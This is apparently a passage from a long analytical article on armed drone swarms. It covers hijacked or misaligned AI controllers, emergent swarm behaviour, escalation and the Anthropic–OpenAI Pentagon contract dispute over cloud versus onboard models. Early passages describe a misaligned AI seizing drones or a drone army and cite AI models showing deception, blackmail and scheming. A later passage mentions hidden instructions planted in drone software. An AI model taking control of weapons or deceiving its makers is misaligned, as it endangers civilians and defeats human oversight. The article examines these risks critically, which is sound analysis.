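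The intruder might also be a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Amodei argues that such an AI could be dangerous without a body because it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build its own robots. If an army had already made the AI its central controller, the AI wouldn't need to break in.

He rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably try to seize power, and says that even calling it probable relies too much on theory. But he warns that some problems might not appear until after testing, and AI models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming. This behaviour is evidence that AI models can act in ways their makers didn't want. None of it comes from an AI in command of armed drones, so it is conjecture that it would lead to a military takeover.

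Designers can make a captured controller less useful by requiring the drones to check that several separate offices have approved an order. Suppose an intruder has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking over each of three offices. The chance of taking over all three is 0.0125 per cent. But if each office also has an independent 5 per cent chance of being out of action, there is a 14 per cent chance that the army can't send a lawful order.

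Commanders of nuclear forces face the same problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Scharre calls it the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the rightful commander gives the order, and never without that order. Requiring approval from any two of the three offices is a compromise. The chance that an intruder controls enough offices to approve an order is then 0.7 per cent, and so is the chance that too few offices are working to approve one. Both figures assume that the offices are independent, and would be much too low if all three used software with the same flaw.

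### Behaviour that nobody planned

Michael Klare, an American writer on defence, warned in an early 2024 article that a swarm might act in ways no human intended. In his scenario, commanders give the drones a goal, such as destroying every radar in an area, but don't tell them how to achieve it. The drones communicate and choose their own tactics. Jamming then cuts them off from people, and the swarm continues on its own as an "alien group-mind".

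He fears that the swarm might attack its own side or hit a communications centre that an enemy uses for both nuclear and conventional forces. The enemy could mistake a strike on the centre for the start of a nuclear attack. Designers would probably program the drones to return to base if they lost contact, but he wonders whether the swarm could override this instruction.

This argument combines two claims. Emergent coordination, in which a group forms patterns that nobody programmed into any single member, is well established. The claim that a group of drones could develop a will of its own and reject its instructions is conjecture. For this, Klare cites only "limited test data", which he says suggests that linked drones might choose tactics no human pilot would think of, but drones could do that while still pursuing the goals they were given.

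The experiments and simulations described earlier produced much less dramatic unplanned behaviour, such as uneven spacing, collisions and too many munitions attacking the same target. But a mistake that spreads from one drone to others could kill many people even if the group has no mind or purpose.

Drones in a group could also accidentally keep a safety rule from triggering. Suppose each drone has to return to base if it receives no messages for a minute, but its software counts messages from other drones. If jamming cuts the whole group off from its commanders, the drones will keep receiving messages from one another and carry on, even though each is following its instructions exactly. Engineers could prevent this by requiring a recent signed message from a human commander, but they would have to notice the problem first.

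Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue more broadly that groups of AI systems bring dangers that single systems don't. They distinguish three kinds of failure. Systems with the same goal can fail to work together, systems with different goals can come into conflict, and systems that ought to compete can collude. They also warn that a group might develop dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has.

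Their report draws on real events and experiments, but it covers AI in general, including financial trading and personal assistants. It also says that groups of advanced AI systems are still rare, and that those in use often work under tight control, as in automated warehouses. It therefore gives stronger support for testing military drones in groups than for predicting that armed swarms will develop their own goals. Developers still test most AI systems one at a time, which wouldn't reveal a problem like the faulty safety rule.

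### When opposing systems react to each other

Two drone forces could get out of control even if each did what its commanders designed it to do. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can faithfully serve their owners and still come into conflict if their owners want different things. On a border, one side's drones might mistake a sudden movement by the other's for an attack and fire, and the other side would then respond to a real attack.

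Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that this could lead to a "flash war". He compares it to a flash crash, in which stock prices plunge because trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too sharply, but in a war nobody has the authority to stop both sides.

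Suppose each side answers every attack with 20 per cent more drones than that attack used. If the first attack uses one drone, the thirtieth response uses 1.2³⁰, or about 237. If each side instead responds with 20 per cent fewer drones, the fighting soon dies out. The speed of the responses doesn't affect whether the fighting grows or dies out, but it does affect how long people have to decide to hold back. Thirty responses take five minutes if each takes ten seconds, and 30 hours if people take an hour over each one.

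The comparison with stock trading is less worrying when drones have far to fly. Trading programs exchange messages almost instantly, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second needs over an hour to cover 200 km, so the two governments have time to speak by phone. But if the two forces are within a kilometre of each other, the drones can attack in 20 seconds. Very fast escalation is therefore most plausible where opposing drones patrol close together during a crisis.

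Scharre warned about patrols of this kind in 2016. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, since it won't come back. But an army can send a reusable drone on patrol without intending to attack. If that drone can choose its own targets, its software might start the fighting.

He thinks people are better at handling vague orders, such as an order to defend themselves without starting a war. His best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would use far more missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

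The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a modern language model could perhaps also weigh the stakes and question the warning. Scharre accepted that it might, but preferred to be cautious. Petrov's case can't settle this, because he was judging a simple warning system rather than competing with modern AI, but it does show the value of having time to check a second source.

The pressure to remove people may still grow. If an enemy's drones make worse but faster decisions, an army that waits for human approval could lose. Scharre expects swarms of thousands fighting along a whole front to be several decades away, and no known conflict has escalated this way between autonomous forces. Klare reports that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, also warned in 2021 of unintended escalation. This warning was a forecast too, since the commission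 called the interactions between such weapons "untested". The commission still urged the US military to adopt AI quickly.

### Where broken links help and where they don't

Jamming tends to cut off a distant controller's orders first, which makes it harder for anyone, whether a dictator, a hacker or an AI, to direct a huge force minute by minute across a battlefield. But people can also control drones before launch, when there may be no radio link to jam.

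The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, but whoever wrote their target list decided what they would all look for. Ukraine's long-range drones similarly follow routes that people plan in advance. A central planner can attack with thousands of such drones without sending them another message after launch.

Even earlier, someone in the factory could add a hidden instruction that takes effect on a certain date or in a certain place, without a signal. An intruder could also replace a software update, such as one of Scaleout's retrained recognition models, with a harmful one. The drones could install it at their base, out of reach of any enemy jammer. Armies can require several people to inspect and sign each update, but a well-hidden instruction might still get through.

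| Danger | What cutting the links during a mission does | What it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|
| A leader misuses the force | Blocks new orders | Targets loaded before launch |
| The same fault in every drone | Prevents people from recalling the drones | The faulty software |
| An intruder holds the controller | Blocks the intruder's new orders | Changes made before launch |
| Unplanned group behaviour | Stops mistakes from spreading by radio | Coordination by sight and each drone's own rules |
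| Rapid escalation | Slows responses that need a distant controller, but also blocks orders to stop | Drones that return fire by themselves |

If drones share a fault, people need a link to stop them, so a broken link can make some of these dangers worse. A stronger link would help with that, but it would also give an intruder or a dictator more control. A separate link that can carry only an order to stop would be safer. An enemy would still want to capture it, but could use it only to ground the drones, not to aim them.

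### Control at home

A government that uses drones against its own people faces far less jamming than an army at the front. It controls the radio frequencies and can put antennas on tall buildings or use the mobile-phone network. Attack drones can carry the hardware to connect to that network. A Russian V2U, for example, had a SIM card inside. The government can also charge and repair its drones at police stations instead of transporting them to a battlefield.

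Following every citizen, as in Amodei's scenario, would still be very difficult. Choussat estimates that tiny drones can fly for half an hour. If recharging takes an hour, following one person all day would require three of them. A city of 10 million people would need 30 million drones, which would take 15 years to build at Ukraine's 2024 production rate.

A government could follow only its opponents, though, and Amodei also expects powerful AI to list them by searching people's communications. If one person in 1,000 were on the list, the same city would need only 30,000 drones, less than a week's production at Ukraine's rate. Cameras and phones could do most of the tracking, so even fewer drones might be enough. Russia and Ukraine already make drones on this scale, but they lack software that could run so many of them without thousands of people who might refuse.

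Protesters could try to jam the drones, but the police could locate a jammer by its signal. Drones that already carried a list of addresses could continue without new orders. If the drones used the mobile network, jamming it would also cut off the protesters' phones.

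## Does keeping advanced AI off the drones remove the danger?

An AI that directs a whole drone force doesn't have to be on any of the drones. Where to run such an AI became a practical question in February 2026, when the Pentagon was negotiating with the American companies Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A model can run on or near the weapon (at the edge) or in a distant data centre reached over a network (in the cloud). OpenAI signed a contract that keeps its models in the cloud and said this meant the models couldn't power autonomous weapons. Anthropic had rejected the same idea because a model in the cloud could still make battlefield decisions.

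### What each side argued

The Pentagon wanted to use the companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Surveillance was an obstacle as well as weapons. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, the two sides were still arguing at the end about whether Claude could analyse bulk data on Americans.

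OpenAI reached its own agreement that night and explained it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device itself, so a contract that covers only the cloud can't lead to one. As further safeguards, OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that check how customers use its models), has security-cleared staff working with the military, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

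The account of Anthropic's objection comes from one unnamed person familiar with the talks, interviewed by The Atlantic. The magazine's article, *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, describes the line between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Mesh networks can connect drones to data centres, and armies will want to keep that connection because the strongest models run there. A Pentagon cloud programme also aims to move computing closer to the fighting, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the article. The source saw little ethical difference between a model making battlefield decisions from Virginia and one making them in the war zone.

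Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. In remarks broadcast on WBUR radio (2026), Amodei said that today's AI is too unpredictable for them, and that there has to be some way of overseeing a large drone army that acts without soldiers. Better models would solve the unpredictability but not the oversight problem, which is his worry that too few people would control too much force. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, wrote in her newsletter that Anthropic's stance was therefore less principled than it seemed, The Decoder reports.

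The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, made its case in a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said the military needed to give swarms of armed drones more autonomy because rivals such as China could do the same, and that it needed a "reliable, steady partner" that wouldn't back out halfway. Anthropic had offered exceptions for particular cases, including one involving a drone swarm, but Michael said he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years.

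He is right that an army can't renegotiate with a supplier during a battle, but his examples were mostly about defence. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile. In another, a laser shoots down drones above sleeping soldiers. Ships have long had the Phalanx gun for similar emergencies, and it doesn't need a language model. His examples support autonomy where threats arrive quickly and few civilians are nearby, but they are much weaker support for drones that search a town for people to attack.

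### Which tasks a distant model can do

The companies' claims are easier to judge one task at a time.

| Task | Can a model in a data centre do it? | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| List targets and plan routes before launch | Yes | None once the drones have the plan |
| Divide targets among drones in flight | Yes, using short reports from the drones | Stops new assignments |
| Choose a target that appears during the mission | Yes, if a drone can send an image or description | Leaves the choice to the drone |
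| Steer the last seconds of an attack | Poorly, even with a good link | Leaves the steering to the drone |
| Call off an attack | Yes | Blocks the order |

OpenAI's argument is strongest for the last seconds of a drone's flight. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, and Virginia is about 8,000 km from Kyiv, so a round trip would take at least 80 milliseconds, plus the model's computing time. Scaleout's onboard software would make two to four steering corrections in those 80 milliseconds. If a large model took two seconds to respond, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel another 40 metres. That might not matter if the target were a parked truck, but a jammer near the truck could cut the link.

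However, terminal guidance doesn't need an advanced model, as The Fourth Law's cheap module shows. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that in drones like those in Ukraine, a small onboard vision program can judge whether something is a target while larger models do the rest in the cloud. An army can therefore obey a rule that keeps advanced AI in the cloud and still have a distant model choose the targets and a cheap onboard one guide the drones into them.

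The advanced model may not need a link to the drones. It could go through satellite images and phone records overnight and produce a list of 1,000 addresses, which the drones load before take-off. It could also label the training images for the drones' recognition software, or write some of their code. Its mistakes could then end up on every drone, even if the model never left the data centre.

Some weapons also have links that an enemy can't easily jam. In Michael's missile example, a launcher at a fixed base could have a buried fibre cable to a data centre. Ninety seconds is long enough for a distant model to identify the missile and order a shot without human approval. OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment therefore holds for drones that fight under heavy jamming, but not for weapons in general. OpenAI would have to rely on its other safeguards to prevent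 its models from being used this way.

A company that keeps its advanced model in the cloud can watch how customers use it, correct it and switch it off, as Starlink did with Russia's smuggled terminals. It can't do that with a copy on a drone that has lost its link. A model in the cloud also can't go on choosing targets after jamming cuts it off from the drones. Keeping the model there gives the company a chance to refuse, but it also puts the battlefield decisions of many drones in one place, which creates dangers of capture and shared error.

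OpenAI has also released a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the cloud-only rule can't contain it. Two teams included the model in their winning bids for the Pentagon's contest to direct drone swarms by voice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). People familiar with the bids said the model would only translate a commander's words into digital instructions and would have no role in choosing targets. OpenAI called its involvement cursory and said it would make sure any use followed its policies.

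In a diagram from one bid, OpenAI's software sits between the human operator and the machines. Even if the software only translates commands, it can do harm. One of the Pentagon's sample commands tells all groups of uncrewed boats to move 5 kilometres east. If the model turned "east" into "west", every boat would go the wrong way, even though none had malfunctioned. Some defence officials also worried about this use of AI and wanted to limit it to translation.

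### Can the company tell how the military uses its model?

OpenAI has publicly promised that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it has published is narrower. It bans this use only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause doesn't forbid the use. OpenAI says the laws and policies of February 2026 will still apply under the contract even if the government later weakens them, but this helps only if those rules were already strict.

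Shoker also objects to the word "direct". She thinks it could let OpenAI's models form part of an autonomous weapon as long as they don't make the final decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* finds a similar gap between human "oversight", which Anthropic wanted, and human "responsibility", which OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised. The two differ because a court can hold a commander responsible for an attack that no person checked beforehand.

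Classifiers may not catch the problem either, because they examine requests to the model and its answers, and an officer's decision to approve a strike happens outside those exchanges. Transformer cites an anonymous source, first quoted by the news site The Verge, who said the classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before the strike or block a use that the government considers lawful. OpenAI disputes the wider point, saying its technical safeguards let it verify for itself that the military respects its limits.

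A person's approval can also be a weak safeguard. An officer with eight hours to approve 1,000 targets has about 29 seconds for each. OpenAI warned in its July 2026 national security principles that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess what it proposes. The principles require people to make informed decisions about the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on a system's use, but not about every action. OpenAI doesn't rule out using its models for targeting, though it says such uses need closer scrutiny.

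That standard would allow more than the phrase "no autonomous weapons" suggests. In the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia, for example, people had apparently chosen the place and the kinds of target. The strike would fail OpenAI's standard if those people hadn't properly considered the danger to civilians, but nobody could tell that from the drone's software. The principles don't mention cloud or edge computing. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) said that the company's earlier contract limits still applied and that it supported laws on autonomous weapons. The company hadn't changed that position by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

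OpenAI's staff are a further safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how much power they have. A contract document in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) allows the company's engineers to work at military commands, but the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight" before releasing the document. Altman reportedly told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions, so an engineer might be able to report a worrying strike plan but not stop it.

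Anthropic's limits left a similar gap. US forces used its models in their bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. This could comply with a ban on fully autonomous weapons if people made the final decisions. Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that The Intercept says killed 120 schoolchildren. A supplier that doesn't know what its model contributed to an attack can't judge whether people had enough control over the attack.

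Models themselves can also refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

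An AI's refusal protects people if the order is unlawful, but if the order is lawful, the army has a tool that fails when it is needed. Commanders of nuclear forces face the same dilemma. With AI, it has now reached the courts. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that the company might design Claude to block tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

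A month earlier, a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under another law. She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Neither court decided whether using AI in weapons is safe, and the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems.

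Even if one company enforced its limits perfectly, the Pentagon could use another company's model to choose the targets. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May, eight companies, including Google, SpaceX and OpenAI, had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The documents The Intercept obtained from Google's and xAI's contracts have no oversight section like OpenAI's, though the government hadn't yet released the papers covering their classified work.

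### What public rules cover

A public rule could bind every supplier. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract cites. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. As Transformer points out, the directive bans neither. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

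Shoker says that Anthropic's demands essentially matched this policy, which makes the Pentagon's reaction look partly like a show of strength. But a requirement for appropriate judgement isn't the same as a ban. The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive, but it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract.

The directive classifies a weapon by what it does, not by where its computer is, so it avoids the main weakness of a cloud-only rule. How it applies to a group is less clear. For example, an unarmed scout drone might pick a truck and tell an armed drone to destroy it. If lawyers assess each drone separately, neither is an autonomous weapon, because no single drone both selects and attacks the target. Yet the pair finds and destroys the truck without any human decision. The same is true if a model in a data centre does the scout's job.

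Lawyers can close this gap by treating everything that takes part in the attack as one system. A 2024 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons did roughly that. It described an autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without human intervention. That wording could cover both a swarm and a distant model that gives it targets. It would settle much of the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic, because moving the model to the cloud wouldn't take it out of the weapon system.

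| Form of attack | Rule that keeps advanced AI in the cloud | Ban on systems that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced model on the drone chooses | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A small onboard program chooses | Allows it | Blocks it |
| A cloud model chooses and the drones attack | Allows it | Blocks it if the model counts as part of the weapon |
| A person chooses and the swarm divides the targets | Allows it | Allows it |
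| Drones fly separately to coordinates chosen by a person | Allows it | Allows it |

Neither rule limits the number of drones or bans coordination. A group of drones using Auterion's Nemyx would remain legal under both as long as an operator selected the targets.

### Is a swarm one weapon or many?

Treating the swarm as one weapon closes the gap between the scout and the armed drone but creates a different problem. If an operator selects a convoy of ten trucks for ten drones to divide among themselves, the American directive could treat the swarm as semi-autonomous, because the operator chose a specific group of targets. This seems reasonable, since the drones attack only what a person has already seen. That classification is harder to defend if the operator selects "all the military vehicles in this valley" and leaves the drones to find them, because they could mistake a bus for a military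 vehicle.

The risk from a single approval also grows with the size of the swarm. If each drone makes one wrong attack per ten hours of searching, one drone searching for half an hour would make 0.05 wrong attacks on average. A hundred drones would average five, with the same area, time limit and software. A rule that limits where and how long each drone can search, but not how many drones one person can launch, would not prevent this increase.

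The laws of war complicate the counting further. Before an attack, commanders have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but with a swarm, "attack" could mean the whole mission or each drone's strike. If a swarm spreads over ten villages, the mission might look acceptable overall even if the strike in one village clearly isn't. People have to control a large swarm as a whole, for reasons explained in the UN research institute's 2020 study, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged each strike.

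It may work best for lawyers to treat the swarm and any distant model as one system when they ask whether a machine selects the targets, but to look at each strike separately when they ask what a person knew and approved. This standard would be hard to meet with a large swarm attacking moving targets, because the operator might not have time to consider each strike. The army would then have to use fewer drones, choose a simpler area or accept that machines are making the decisions.

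### What states agreed in November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Moyes noted in 2019 that the prospect of armed swarms had made those talks more urgent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but the treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one.

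The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

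The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would cover drones like those in *Slaughterbots*, whether or not they cooperated. It wouldn't cover drones sent to the coordinates of an apartment building, though the laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Since 2021 the Red Cross has also proposed limits on the scale of an autonomous weapon's use, which could restrict how many drones a single decision could launch.

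Inspectors would find it difficult to check any of these rules. Transformer notes that people still take part in some attacks only because someone chose to set up the software that way. Two drones with the same camera, computer and explosive can differ in whether they wait for a person's approval, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update shortly before launch.
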